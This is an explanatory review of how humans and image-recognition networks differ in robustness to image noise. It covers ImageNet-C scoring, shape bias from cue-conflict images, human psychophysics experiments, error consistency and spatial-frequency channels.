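# Robustness to Image Noise in Humans and Neural Networks, and Whether Shape-Biased Training Closes the Gap

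## Image noise, object shape and how each is scored

Robustness to image noise is the ability to keep recognising what a picture shows after random variation has altered its pixels. People do this well and can, for example, recognise a dog in a grainy night photograph or a bus through a wet windscreen. The image-recognition networks of the 2010s did about as well as people on clean photographs but much worse on those with noise, blur or fog. An explanation that became influential late in that decade was that people recognise objects by shape while networks rely on surface texture, which noise degrades long before it degrades shape. If so, training networks to rely on shape should make them robust.

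That idea raises three questions that need separate answers: whether a given training method makes a network more robust at all, whether it makes the network as robust as humans, and whether shape is the reason for any improvement.

### Classifiers, ImageNet and unfamiliar pictures

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns one label from a fixed list. A colour picture of the usual size, 224 by 224 pixels, contains 150,528 numbers because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A neural network uses many steps of simple arithmetic to turn these numbers into a score for each label, then returns the label with the highest score. The arithmetic depends on numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, labelled pictures are run through the network, and each weight is adjusted slightly in the direction that raises the score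 of the right label. Nobody specifies which properties of a picture the network should use, so it can learn to use any that separate the classes in the training pictures, including texture.

Most of the experiments use one of two network designs. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, so each number in its first layer depends on a few neighbouring pixels. Later layers combine neighbouring results, so each number depends on a wider window of pixels (its receptive field), still centred on one spot (*An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, 2024). AlexNet, from 2012, and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network used in nearly every study of this subject, are both convolutional. The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), cuts the picture into square patches, and its attention layers relate every patch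 to every other from the first layer on. It has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. Trained only on ImageNet, it scored a few points below comparable convolutional networks, but it matched or beat them when trained on between 14 million and 300 million pictures.

Most of these networks learn from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The version in common use comes from an annual competition, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). It has 1,000 classes (120 of them dog breeds), 1,281,167 training pictures and 50,000 validation pictures, 50 for each class. Another 100,000 test pictures have secret labels, so researchers usually report accuracy on the validation set. Their basic measure is the top-1 error, the share of pictures for which the network's highest-scoring class differs from the label. A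 thousand classes are too many for volunteers to keep in mind, so studies that include people often merge some of the classes into 16 everyday categories such as bear, bicycle and oven.

Russakovsky and colleagues checked the labels of 1,500 ImageNet test pictures and found five mistakes. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 15% to 21% of validation pictures show objects from more than one ImageNet class. These findings can both be right, because the paid workers who checked the labels only had to confirm that the named object was somewhere in the picture, so a correct label may be one of several that fit. Some of what counts as a network's error is therefore open to dispute, which weakens claims about absolute accuracy more than comparisons between two networks on the same pictures.

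The validation pictures came from the same kind of web search as the training pictures, so accuracy on them measures performance within the training distribution. The match is only rough. For example, Kisel and colleagues found that the "canoe" class has many real canoes in the training set but only kayaks in the validation set. A test outside the training distribution uses pictures that differ systematically from the training pictures. Corruptions create such a difference by degrading a picture without changing what it shows. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy over a range of corruptions. Adversarial robustness instead concerns the worst small change that an attacker can tailor to a particular network.

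To count as robust in this sense, a network must do well on a corruption it was not trained on, since doing well on a kind of noise used in training is ordinary test performance.

### Noise, one pixel at a time

The usual recipe adds a random number to every pixel. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, use it in a form equivalent to this:

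x′ = clip(x + σ · e)

x is the original value of a pixel in one colour channel, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). e is a fresh draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The clip operation sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, because standard image files can't store values outside that range.

At σ = 0.08, the mildest setting in the standard benchmark, a draw of e = 1.5 changes a pixel with the value 0.60 to 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72, a slightly lighter grey. At σ = 0.38, the harshest setting, the same draw gives 0.60 + 0.57 = 1.17, which is clipped to 1. A draw of e = −1 changes the pixel to 0.52 at the mildest setting and to 0.22 at the harshest. This pixel is almost never clipped at the mildest setting, but at the harshest it is clipped about one time in five, and its original value then can't be recovered.

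*ConwayNet* (2026), a paper on a network design that borrows from the Game of Life, gives formulas for two related corruptions. Shot noise imitates a camera that counts particles of light. It replaces each pixel value x with k/c, where k is a random count that averages c · x. With c = 60, a pixel at 0.60 has a count of about 36, give or take 6, so its value varies by about 0.10. With c = 3, the count averages less than two, and the pixel's value can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. Impulse noise sets a fraction of the pixels to either 0 or 1, ranging from 3% to 27% over the benchmark's five settings.

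Studies with human volunteers often blend instead of adding. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision*, made each test picture T from an object picture S and a picture of pure noise N:

T = w · S + (1 − w) · N

When an image is blended with noise, w is the weight given to the image, so the object is clean at w = 1 and only noise remains at w = 0. At w = 0.25 the object keeps a quarter of its contrast, whereas additive noise doesn't change the object's contrast except where values clip. Thresholds from studies that blend in noise therefore can't be applied to studies that add it, and comparisons between people and networks are safe only when both are tested on the same pictures.

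### Coarse and fine: white and correlated noise

Spatial frequency measures how finely brightness varies across an image. In a picture of a knitted jumper, the outline has a low spatial frequency, the cable pattern a middle one, and the single stitches a high one. Researchers measure spatial frequency in cycles per image, where one cycle is a light band plus a dark band. In a picture 224 pixels wide, each cycle spans 128 pixels at 1.75 cycles per image and two pixels at 112 cycles per image, the finest pattern the pixel grid can hold. Each doubling of frequency is an octave. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) cover this whole range with seven bands, each one octave wide, and add noise to one band at a time.

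The additive formula draws a separate value for each pixel, which produces white noise that looks like the static on an untuned television. White noise has equal power at all spatial frequencies, but it looks fine-grained because a two-dimensional image can contain many more fine patterns than coarse ones. Each octave therefore has about four times the total power of the octave below it.

Correlated noise looks more like smoke. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so most of the power is at low spatial frequencies. Jang and colleagues produced it by measuring the average amplitude of each spatial frequency in 800 photographs. They kept those amplitudes, randomised the positions of the underlying waves and converted the result back into an image. As in natural scenes, amplitude is roughly inversely proportional to frequency, so a pattern at 40 cycles per image has about a tenth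 of the amplitude, and a hundredth of the power, of one at 4 cycles.

White noise should be easier to remove than correlated noise. Averaging a block of 4 by 4 pixels divides the standard deviation of independent noise by four, so σ = 0.38 falls to about 0.10 (ignoring clipping), though the finest detail is lost. Averaging does little against correlated noise, because all sixteen pixels are off in the same direction. Jang and colleagues were therefore surprised that white noise harmed the standard networks they tested more than correlated noise did, the reverse of what they found in people.

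### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

The standard benchmark is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by applying 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the ImageNet validation images. Three of the corruptions are noise: Gaussian (the additive kind above), shot and impulse. The others are four blurs (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Noise accounts for only a fifth of the total, so a method can improve its overall score without improving on noise.

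Some corruptions are harder than others, and the scoring corrects for this with AlexNet as the reference. For each corruption one adds up the network's top-1 errors over the five severities and divides by AlexNet's sum:

corruption error = (sum of the network's five errors) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's five errors)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over all 15 corruptions, in percent. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. Here is the calculation for ResNet-50 on two of the corruptions, with errors averaged over the five severities (which gives the same ratio as summing them):

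| Corruption | AlexNet error | ResNet-50 error | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 70.7% | 70.7 ÷ 88.6 = 79.8% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 32.0% | 32.0 ÷ 56.5 = 56.6% |

If these were the only two corruptions, the mCE would be (79.8 + 56.6) ÷ 2 = 68.2, but over all fifteen it is 76.7. Because each error is divided by AlexNet's, progress on easy corruptions counts for more. Reducing a network's error by ten percentage points lowers its corruption error by 11 points for Gaussian noise and by almost 18 for brightness changes.

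A network can also have a low mCE because it is more accurate overall. Hendrycks and Dietterich add a relative version that first subtracts each network's error on clean pictures (23.9% for ResNet-50 and 43.5% for AlexNet). Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 then loses 46.8 points and AlexNet 45.1, a ratio of 104%. Over the whole benchmark, ResNet-50 has a relative score of 105, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes on corrupted pictures because it makes fewer on clean ones, and corruption reduces its accuracy about as much as AlexNet's. Both scores use AlexNet as the baseline, so neither measures how far a network is from human level.

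### Shape, texture and pictures in which they disagree

The commonly used definitions of shape and texture come from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They define shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including inner contours as well as the silhouette. They define a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. Elephant skin is a texture, and so is a shelf packed with bottles, but a single bottle is not.

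Silhouettes and line drawings have little or no texture, so they could be used to test whether an observer relies on shape or texture. Networks do poorly on them, but this is hard to interpret because the networks were trained on photographs, which differ from drawings in much more than texture. Geirhos and colleagues wanted pictures that kept more of the statistics of natural images, so they used style transfer to make cue-conflict images, which have the shape of one class and the texture of another. A trained network processes an object picture and a texture picture. The algorithm records which visual features occur where in the object picture, but only which features occur together in the texture picture, averaged over all positions. It then adjusts the pixels of a new picture step by step until its features match both records as closely as possible. The result is, for instance, a cat's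 outline filled with elephant skin.

The test images came from 160 object photographs on white backgrounds and 48 textures, spread evenly over the 16 everyday categories. All four test networks classified each of these source pictures correctly. Each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category had five images, 1,280 in all. Eighty of those paired a category with itself, leaving 1,200 in which shape and texture conflicted. The volunteers were told that there was no right or wrong answer and clicked on the category they saw.

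Shape bias is then a simple share:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

If a network gives the shape category for 180 of the 1,200 images, the texture category for 620 and some third category for 400, its shape bias is 180 ÷ 800 = 22.5%, because the 400 other answers are excluded. Geirhos and colleagues measured 22.1% for ResNet-50, 42.9% for AlexNet and 95.9% for people. Because the score is a ratio, it doesn't measure how often an observer recognises either cue. A network that gets the shape right on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that gets 80% and 20%. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give this as one of their reasons for distrusting the score in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*.

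### Two forms of the shape hypothesis

Geirhos and colleagues argued that all sorts of noise easily distort local texture while an object's shape stays relatively stable, and they offered reliance on shape as a "compellingly simple explanation" of human robustness. This is the strong form of the shape hypothesis, in which reliance on shape causes robustness. It implies that anything that makes a network rely more on shape will also make it more robust, other things being equal.

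The weak form of the hypothesis is that shape bias and robustness tend to rise together, which could be true even with no causal link between them. The best-known way to raise shape bias is to train on stylised images, which are photographs that an algorithm has repainted in the style of paintings. Repainting makes texture useless as a clue to the class, but it also exposes the network to far more varied pictures, and the variety alone might produce the robustness. The trend also has exceptions. AlexNet has nearly twice the shape bias of ResNet-50 but makes more errors on ImageNet-C, although its relative score is slightly better.

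Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, point out that earlier work had established only a correlation. Separating the two forms requires an intervention that raises shape bias without the added variety. They propose training on edge maps, black-and-white pictures that keep an object's contours and discard its texture. If the strong form is right, a network trained this way should be more robust to noise and blur. If its shape bias rises but its robustness does not, the strong form becomes doubtful, though the weak form may still hold for stylised images in particular. The opposite result, a network that becomes robust while its shape bias stays the same, would be less informative, because it would show that robustness can have other causes without ruling out shape as one cause.

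## Humans and networks classifying the same noisy images

ImageNet-C scores don't show how far a network is from human level, so researchers have also tested people and networks on the same degraded pictures. Two groups started doing this in 2017, using well-known networks from 2012 to 2015. Later networks trained on far more pictures do much better, but this section reports the older accuracies because the shape hypothesis was proposed to explain them.

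### Ten breeds of dog

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, recruited 15 people online to sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds. The study used dogs because similar-looking classes make the task hard. The volunteers first browsed 250 labelled examples, could look at them again while answering, and had no time limit. Each test picture had either blur or additive white noise at one of five strengths. The harshest noise had a standard deviation of 200 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, or about 0.78 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is twice the harshest setting of ImageNet-C. Dodge and Karam used noise this strong because people in a trial run still did well at a standard deviation of 100.

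Dodge and Karam showed people each picture at its harshest level of noise or blur first, because someone who has seen a clear picture may recognise a noisy copy from memory. A right answer also counted for all the milder levels. After a wrong answer, the picture came back later with less noise or blur. They tested three networks (VGG16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50) by the same rule, after replacing the last layer of each to classify the ten breeds.

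The networks did about as well as people on clean pictures, where people got 92.9% right. People did much better on blurred and noisy pictures, even when Dodge and Karam had retrained the networks on the same kind of degradation. People's accuracy fell faster with blur than with noise, while the networks' accuracy fell faster with noise. A year before the cue-conflict experiments, Dodge and Karam suggested that the filters of a convolutional network may respond to textures, which noise obscures.

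The scoring rule slightly favours people. Someone who makes a new random guess among ten breeds at each of five noise levels has a 41% chance of being right at least once (1 − 0.9⁵), and so can score 41% at the mildest level without recognising anything. Under heavy noise, the original networks assigned most pictures to one or two breeds, and a network that repeats the same wrong answer gains nothing from extra tries. The size of the gap in this study is therefore uncertain, though its direction agrees with experiments that showed each picture only once.

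### Two hundred milliseconds, sixteen categories

Those experiments came from a group at the University of Tübingen. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, tested four kinds of degradation, and Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, extended the work to twelve, with 82,880 human trials. Each trial took 2.2 seconds:

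1. A small square in the middle of the screen held the volunteer's gaze for 300 milliseconds.
2. The picture appeared for 200 milliseconds.
3. A mask, a patch of high-contrast correlated noise, replaced the picture for another 200 milliseconds.
4. Sixteen icons appeared for 1,500 milliseconds, and the volunteer clicked on one. The last click counted, and no click counted as an error.

The experiment shows each picture for only 200 milliseconds and then covers it with noise. This limits, as far as an experiment of this kind can, the signals that later visual areas in the brain send back to earlier ones. These networks have no such feedback because they run their calculation once, from input to output.

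The sixteen categories were five animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six everyday objects (chair, clock, oven, knife, bottle and keyboard), so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Most of the experiments had five or six volunteers, who sat in a dark room with their chins on a rest and each classified up to 1,280 pictures in 47 minutes. Nobody saw the same picture twice within an experiment.

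The networks choose among 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the researchers had to map these to the sixteen categories. They used WordNet, a database of English words that records, for instance, that a German shepherd is a kind of dog. In the 2018 study, they discarded the probabilities of classes outside the sixteen categories, added up the rest within each category, and took the category with the highest sum as the network's answer.

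The rule for converting class probabilities into a category can change the network's answer. Suppose a network gives three dog breeds probabilities of 0.15, 0.12 and 0.10, and gives 0.30 to the only class in another category. Summing the probabilities within each category makes "dog" the answer, at 0.37 against 0.30. The 2017 study used the single most probable class, which would make the other category the answer. A later study from the same group averaged the probabilities within each category, which removes the advantage of categories with many classes, such as "dog".

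### How fast accuracy fell

For the noise test, the 2017 study converted the pictures to greyscale, reduced their contrast to 30%, and added a random number to each pixel, with every value between −w and w equally likely. This is also white noise. It is more harmful at this low contrast than it would be at full contrast. Relative to the contrast of the picture, w = 0.1 is about as strong as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.19 on a full-contrast photograph, a level in the middle of the ImageNet-C range.

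| Observer | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at w = 0.1 | Noise width that leaves about 46% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 0.35 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 0.10 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 0.08 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 0.06 |

With the same noise, people lost 5 percentage points of accuracy, while the networks lost between 46 and 51. People could tolerate between 3.5 and 6 times as much noise as the networks before their accuracy fell to the same level (last column). VGG-16 was 9 points more accurate than people on the noise-free images, so people did not start with an advantage.

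The networks also gave the same answer for most of the noisy pictures. At w = 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of all pictures and GoogLeNet for 86%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 63%. The most frequent answer varied with the type of degradation and did not simply follow the number of training pictures per category. People who could no longer make out the object spread their guesses over the sixteen categories. Geirhos and colleagues speculated that the networks process noise as part of the object and its texture, while people perceive it as a layer in front of the object.

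### Where the gap was large, small or absent

The 2018 study used newer or deeper networks (ResNet-152 and VGG-19, with GoogLeNet kept from the first study) and found that the gap depended heavily on the degradation:

| Gap between people and networks | Degradation |
|---|---|
| Little or none | Conversion to greyscale; colours swapped for their opposites at the same brightness |
| Small, in favour of people | Lower contrast; power equalisation (every picture gets the same average strength at each spatial frequency); phase noise (random shifts in the positions of the waves that make up the picture) |
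| Large, in favour of people | Uniform white noise; blur; high-pass filtering (only fine detail remains); rotation by 90, 180 or 270 degrees; three kinds of eidolon |

An eidolon is a picture that an algorithm has distorted by displacing its local structure, which makes it look smeared or scrambled. At one medium level of distortion in the 2017 study, people recognised 75.3% of eidolons and the three networks averaged 38.3%.

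Much of this fits the shape hypothesis. People kept a big lead over the networks on blurred images, which lose fine texture but keep large outlines. Most of that lead disappeared with phase noise, which breaks up outlines. The rotation result is harder to explain this way, because the networks still fell well behind even though turning a picture on its side changes only the orientation of its shapes and textures.

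The contrast result is less solid than the others because it depends on file format. In the 2017 study, VGG-16 was about as accurate as people on low-contrast pictures saved without compression, while AlexNet and GoogLeNet were less accurate. With JPEG versions of the same pictures, VGG-16's accuracy fell by an average of 8.8 points across the contrast levels, compared with 2.7 points for people. File format made almost no difference in the noise and eidolon tests.

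### White noise against correlated noise

The Tübingen experiments used only white noise when they added noise to pixels. Jang and colleagues tested both white and correlated noise on 20 people and eight standard networks, including AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. Every volunteer saw 800 greyscale photographs from 16 categories for 200 milliseconds each. The researchers blended noise into the photographs and varied w, the weight of the photograph in the blend. For each person and network, they fitted a curve to accuracy at different values of w and read off the threshold, the weight at which accuracy reached 50%. A lower threshold means greater robustness.

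| Observer | Threshold, white noise | Threshold, correlated noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Standard networks | 0.535 | 0.446 |

People needed more of the object when the noise was correlated, while seven of the eight networks needed more when it was white. The gap between people and networks was therefore smaller under correlated noise. At threshold under white noise, the weight of the noise divided by the weight of the object was 0.745 ÷ 0.255 = 2.9 for people and 0.465 ÷ 0.535 = 0.87 for the networks, so people tolerated about 3.4 times as much noise relative to the object. Under correlated noise, the ratios were 2.2 and 1.2, so people tolerated about 1.8 times as much.

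Jang and colleagues did not match the two kinds of noise in power, so the finding that white noise is easier for people partly reflects the strengths they chose. If the white noise had been twice as strong, people as well as networks would have found it harder than correlated noise. But changing the strength would not make 3.4 and 1.8 equal. The standard networks were vulnerable to noise in general and especially to white noise, and a good explanation of the gap has to account for both. The claim that noise damages texture more than shape accounts only for the general vulnerability, unless white noise also does more damage than correlated noise to the particular textures these networks rely on.

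In *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision*, a commentary on the study, Thompson (2021) adds that two kinds of noise are too few to settle how people or networks generalise to new kinds.

### Do people and networks fail on the same pictures?

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on entirely different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency to measure this. For every picture one notes only whether each observer was right or wrong. The observed agreement is the share of pictures on which both were right or both were wrong. Some agreement is bound to arise by chance. For two unrelated observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ it is:

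expected agreement = p₁ · p₂ + (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂)

Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare two raters, measures how much of the remaining room the observers fill:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person classifies 80 of 100 pictures correctly and a network classifies 70 correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on about 56 pictures (0.8 × 0.7) and both wrong on about 6 (0.2 × 0.3), an expected agreement of 0.62. If they are actually both right on 60 and both wrong on 10, the observed agreement is 0.70, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62), or about 0.21. A kappa of 0 means no agreement beyond chance, and 1 means that the two are right and wrong on exactly the same pictures.

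On cue-conflict images, the average kappa between pairs of people was 0.331. Kappa was 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people, and 0.080 between AlexNet and people. The networks agreed with each other far more than people agreed with each other. ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.711 with CORnet-S, which has internal feedback loops and is modelled on the primate visual system, but CORnet-S agreed with people no better than ResNet-50 did. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very likely use different strategies.

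The low figures are less striking given the differences in accuracy. Two observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ can agree on at most 1 − |p₁ − p₂| of the images, because the more accurate one must be right on some that the other gets wrong. People named the shape on about 78% of the cue-conflict images and ResNet-50 on 18%, so their agreement could not exceed 0.40. With an expected agreement of 0.32, the highest possible kappa was about 0.12, and the measured 0.068 is more than half of that. Pairs of people have similar accuracies, so their ceiling is close to 1. The same problem affects line drawings, on which the networks also did very badly. On silhouettes, where accuracies were closer (75% for people and 54% for the average network), agreement with people was not close to zero, and it rose with a network's accuracy on ImageNet.

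The ceiling on kappa matters for the shape hypothesis because networks trained on stylised images agreed with people more. Kappa reached 0.195 for a network with a shape bias of 81%. But a network that names the shape more often also has a higher ceiling, so some of the increase would occur even if its remaining errors were no more like people's than before.

None of these figures comes from noisy images. The evidence on errors under noise is coarser but supports the same conclusion. Dodge and Karam counted how often people and networks mistook each breed for each of the others, and found little correlation between the two sets of mistakes. The 2017 study by Geirhos and colleagues avoided the ceiling problem by giving each observer a different amount of noise, so that all had about the same accuracy. At 80.5% accuracy, people and networks confused much the same categories. At 46% and 17%,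 their confusions were very different, largely because the networks gave one or two answers most of the time.

In a second experiment, Jang and colleagues tested recognition of individual pictures. Each of 800 objects emerged slowly from white noise until the volunteer stopped the display and named it. Some objects could be recognized much earlier than others, and volunteers agreed closely on which ones. The recognition thresholds from one half of the volunteers correlated at 0.94 with those from the other half, while the thresholds of a standard VGG-19 correlated with the human ones at only 0.24.

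### Is the comparison fair?

The most obvious objection to the first dog experiment is that people had a long time to look, a median of six seconds for each clean picture. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, therefore showed pictures for only 100 milliseconds, too briefly for an eye movement. Eight volunteers sorted the pictures into eight easy classes, such as butterflies and flamingos. They still did far better than networks trained on clean pictures, but they clearly beat networks retrained on degraded pictures only at the harshest levels of degradation.

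This experiment had no mask, so the volunteers' brains could go on processing a picture after it had disappeared. The Tübingen trials used a mask, and the gap remained. Feedback in the brain also seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because CORnet-S has feedback loops and its accuracy on degraded pictures fell much as ResNet-50's did. CORnet-S is only one network, though, so this is weak evidence about feedback in general.

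Forced choice may also hide some of the information a network has about an image. The network always returns its top category, so a slight preference for "bottle" can make it answer "bottle" every time. To check this, the supplement to *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* had ResNet-50 draw its answers at random according to its category probabilities, and evened out those probabilities until the answers were as varied as people's. The more varied answers did not help ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell below 10% at a noise width of 0.1, while people scored 75%.

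Several other details favoured the networks. The Tübingen pictures came from the ImageNet training set, so the networks had already trained on clean versions of them. (Jang and colleagues used validation pictures, which were new to both humans and networks.) Volunteers failed to click in time in about 2% of trials, which the researchers counted as errors. The noise strengths also came in random order, which probably lowers human accuracy compared with long runs at one strength.

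In the first half of the 2018 experiments, people saw pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, while the networks received only the central 224 by 224. The researchers corrected this for the second half. The eye's limited resolution is a more serious difference. The pictures covered three degrees of the visual field, so their finest patterns had about 43 cycles per degree, and normal eyesight resolves only about 30. The eye therefore blurs away the finest part of white noise before recognition begins, while a network receives every pixel. This may explain some of people's advantage under white noise, but it can't explain their lead on blurred pictures, which have no fine detail to lose.

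The objection most relevant to training is that people have spent their lives looking through rain, dusk and dirty windows, while a network trained on ImageNet has processed mostly clear photographs. Dodge and Karam raised this against the 2017 Tübingen study, calling it an unfair advantage for the volunteers. Geirhos and colleagues had tested eidolons, distorted images that hardly anyone has seen outside a laboratory, and people still recognised them far better than the networks did, so practice with that particular distortion cannot explain the result. Long experience with many kinds of bad view might still produce a general robustness that carries over to new ones.

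In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) tested whether young children are less robust than adults, using 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. They turned the Tübingen procedure into a game in which the child trained a spy or a detective. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and the children then pointed to one of 16 icons without time pressure. One group saw images with impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise on up to 35% of the pixels, another saw eidolons, and a third saw cue-conflict images.

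The 4- to 6-year-olds made more mistakes than adults at every level, including on pictures without noise. Much of this gap came from a few categories. The children recognised only 36% of undistorted clocks, against 97% for adults, but did nearly as well as adults on cars and airplanes. Relative to their own accuracy on undistorted pictures, they lost about as much to noise as adults did, and only slightly more to eidolons. They also outperformed the networks trained on ImageNet alone. Their shape bias on the cue-conflict images was 88%, so both robustness and reliance on shape are in place by that age, as the shape hypothesis predicts. This doesn't show that one causes the other.

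Huber and colleagues also estimated how many pictures children have seen, from their waking hours and the number of times per second that their eyes settle on a new point. If each of these fixations counts as a new picture, which is surely too generous, 13- to 15-year-olds have seen about 779 million. The one network in the study that matched their robustness had processed 7.2 billion pictures in training, counting repeats. Two networks trained only on ImageNet had processed about as many pictures as a 4- to 6-year-old has seen, on the higher estimates, and were 15% to 30% less robust. But if repeats are excluded and children get a new picture less often than at every fixation, a network trained many times over on 14 million different pictures seems to need about as many as a child.

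The study makes it unlikely that human robustness builds up slowly over decades of seeing objects in poor conditions. It is weaker evidence about the first years of life, because its youngest volunteers were four and each experiment had only three adults for comparison. The choice of pictures also favoured humans, since at least two adults had recognised each picture in earlier experiments. Jang and colleagues, who think that people acquire robustness at least partly by learning, cite earlier research in which children improved considerably between the ages of three and five at recognising objects in pixelated noise. Both findings can be true if most of the learning happens before school age.

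## Which spatial frequencies of noise disrupt recognition

People outperformed the standard networks by more under white noise than under correlated noise, which suggests that people and networks rely on different spatial frequencies. But white noise contains every frequency, so we can't tell from accuracy under white noise which frequencies disrupt recognition.

Critical-band masking identifies the spatial frequencies an observer uses for recognition. The experimenter adds noise confined to a narrow band of frequencies, finds the strength at which recognition fails, and repeats this for other bands. Weak noise stops recognition if it falls in a band the observer relies on, while even strong noise has no effect in a band the observer doesn't use. The bands where noise disrupts recognition make up the observer's channel. Harvey Fletcher developed the method to study hearing, and vision researchers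 later used it to show that people read letters through a single channel one to two octaves wide.

### Fourteen people and 76 networks

Subramanian and colleagues applied the method to photographs, for which people might use a wider channel because photographs contain objects and features of many sizes. They converted ImageNet pictures to greyscale and cut the contrast to 20%, so that strong noise would almost never push a pixel past black or white. They then added Gaussian noise in one of seven octave-wide bands, with a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fourteen people recruited online and 76 pretrained networks sorted the noisy images into the usual sixteen categories. The human participants had no time limit, unlike those in Tübingen.

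The threshold for a band is the noise strength at which accuracy drops to 50%. Subramanian and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each observer's seven thresholds, on a scale where each step up means that half as much noise is enough to lower accuracy to 50%. The curve gives the channel's centre frequency, its bandwidth (the width at half height, in octaves) and its peak noise sensitivity (the height).

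The human channel was 1.00 octave wide, with its centre at 39.6 cycles per image. Subramanian and colleagues put the networks' channels at roughly two to four times that width. The narrowest was 2.30 octaves and the widest 5.98. ResNet-50 has almost the same centre frequency as people but a bandwidth of 4.0 octaves. Converting the two fitted curves back into noise strengths shows what this means in practice:

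| Centre of the noise band (cycles per image) | Threshold, people | Threshold, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75 and 3.5 | above 0.16 | above 0.16 |
| 7 | above 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 14 | above 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 28 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 56 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 112 | above 0.16 | 0.06 |

Noise at 14 or 112 cycles per image reduces ResNet-50's accuracy to 50% at a strength that people barely notice. Within the human channel, ResNet-50 also fails at less than half the noise that people can tolerate, so its wider channel only partly explains its sensitivity to noise.

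A wide channel can hurt recognition under white noise because most of the noise power is at high spatial frequencies. Leaving aside some very fine diagonal patterns, about three quarters of the power is in the top octave, from 56 to 112 cycles per image, and about 19% is in the octave from 28 to 56. An observer that uses only the octave from 28 to 56 therefore admits about a fifth of the noise, while a four-octave channel with the same centre admits nearly all of it. The wide channel also admits more of the picture, so it hurts recognition only where the extra frequencies add more noise than useful detail.

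The estimate that the human channel is one octave wide is uncertain. According to the fitted curve, noise in only two of the seven bands brought people down to 50% accuracy, and the curve peaks between those two bands, where there are no measurements. Fitting each volunteer separately and averaging the results gives 1.43 octaves instead of 1.00. *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* (Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same human answers with a different model and got 1.5 octaves, centred around 14 to 19 cycles per image. The width also depends on the picture. In *Influence of background on the spatial-frequency channel for object recognition* (Subramanian, Majaj and Pelli, 2024), removing the background behind the objects widened the median human channel from 1 octave to about 1.5. The human channel is narrower than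 ResNet-50's on all of these estimates, but the ratio of the widths may be nearer to three than to four, and the position of the human channel is uncertain by an octave or more.

### Why white noise drowns fine detail first

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, treat white noise as a high-frequency corruption, even though it contains low frequencies too, because photographs have so much less power at high frequencies than at low ones. The power of a photograph falls roughly with the square of frequency while that of white noise stays level, which gives a simple signal-to-noise ratio:

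picture power ÷ noise power = k ÷ (σ² · f²)

Here f is the spatial frequency, σ is the strength of the noise, and k is a constant that depends on the picture's contrast. The ratio is 1 at f = √k ÷ σ. The noise is stronger than the picture above this frequency and weaker below it.

Suppose the crossover is at 112 cycles per image when σ = 0.08, the mildest setting of ImageNet-C. All the detail the pixel grid can represent is then at least as strong as the noise, and at 28 cycles per image the picture has 16 times the noise's power. At the harshest setting, σ = 0.38, the crossover drops to 112 × 0.08 ÷ 0.38, or about 24 cycles per image. Detail finer than one light and one dark stripe per nine pixels is then weaker than the noise, but large outlines are still much stronger than it.

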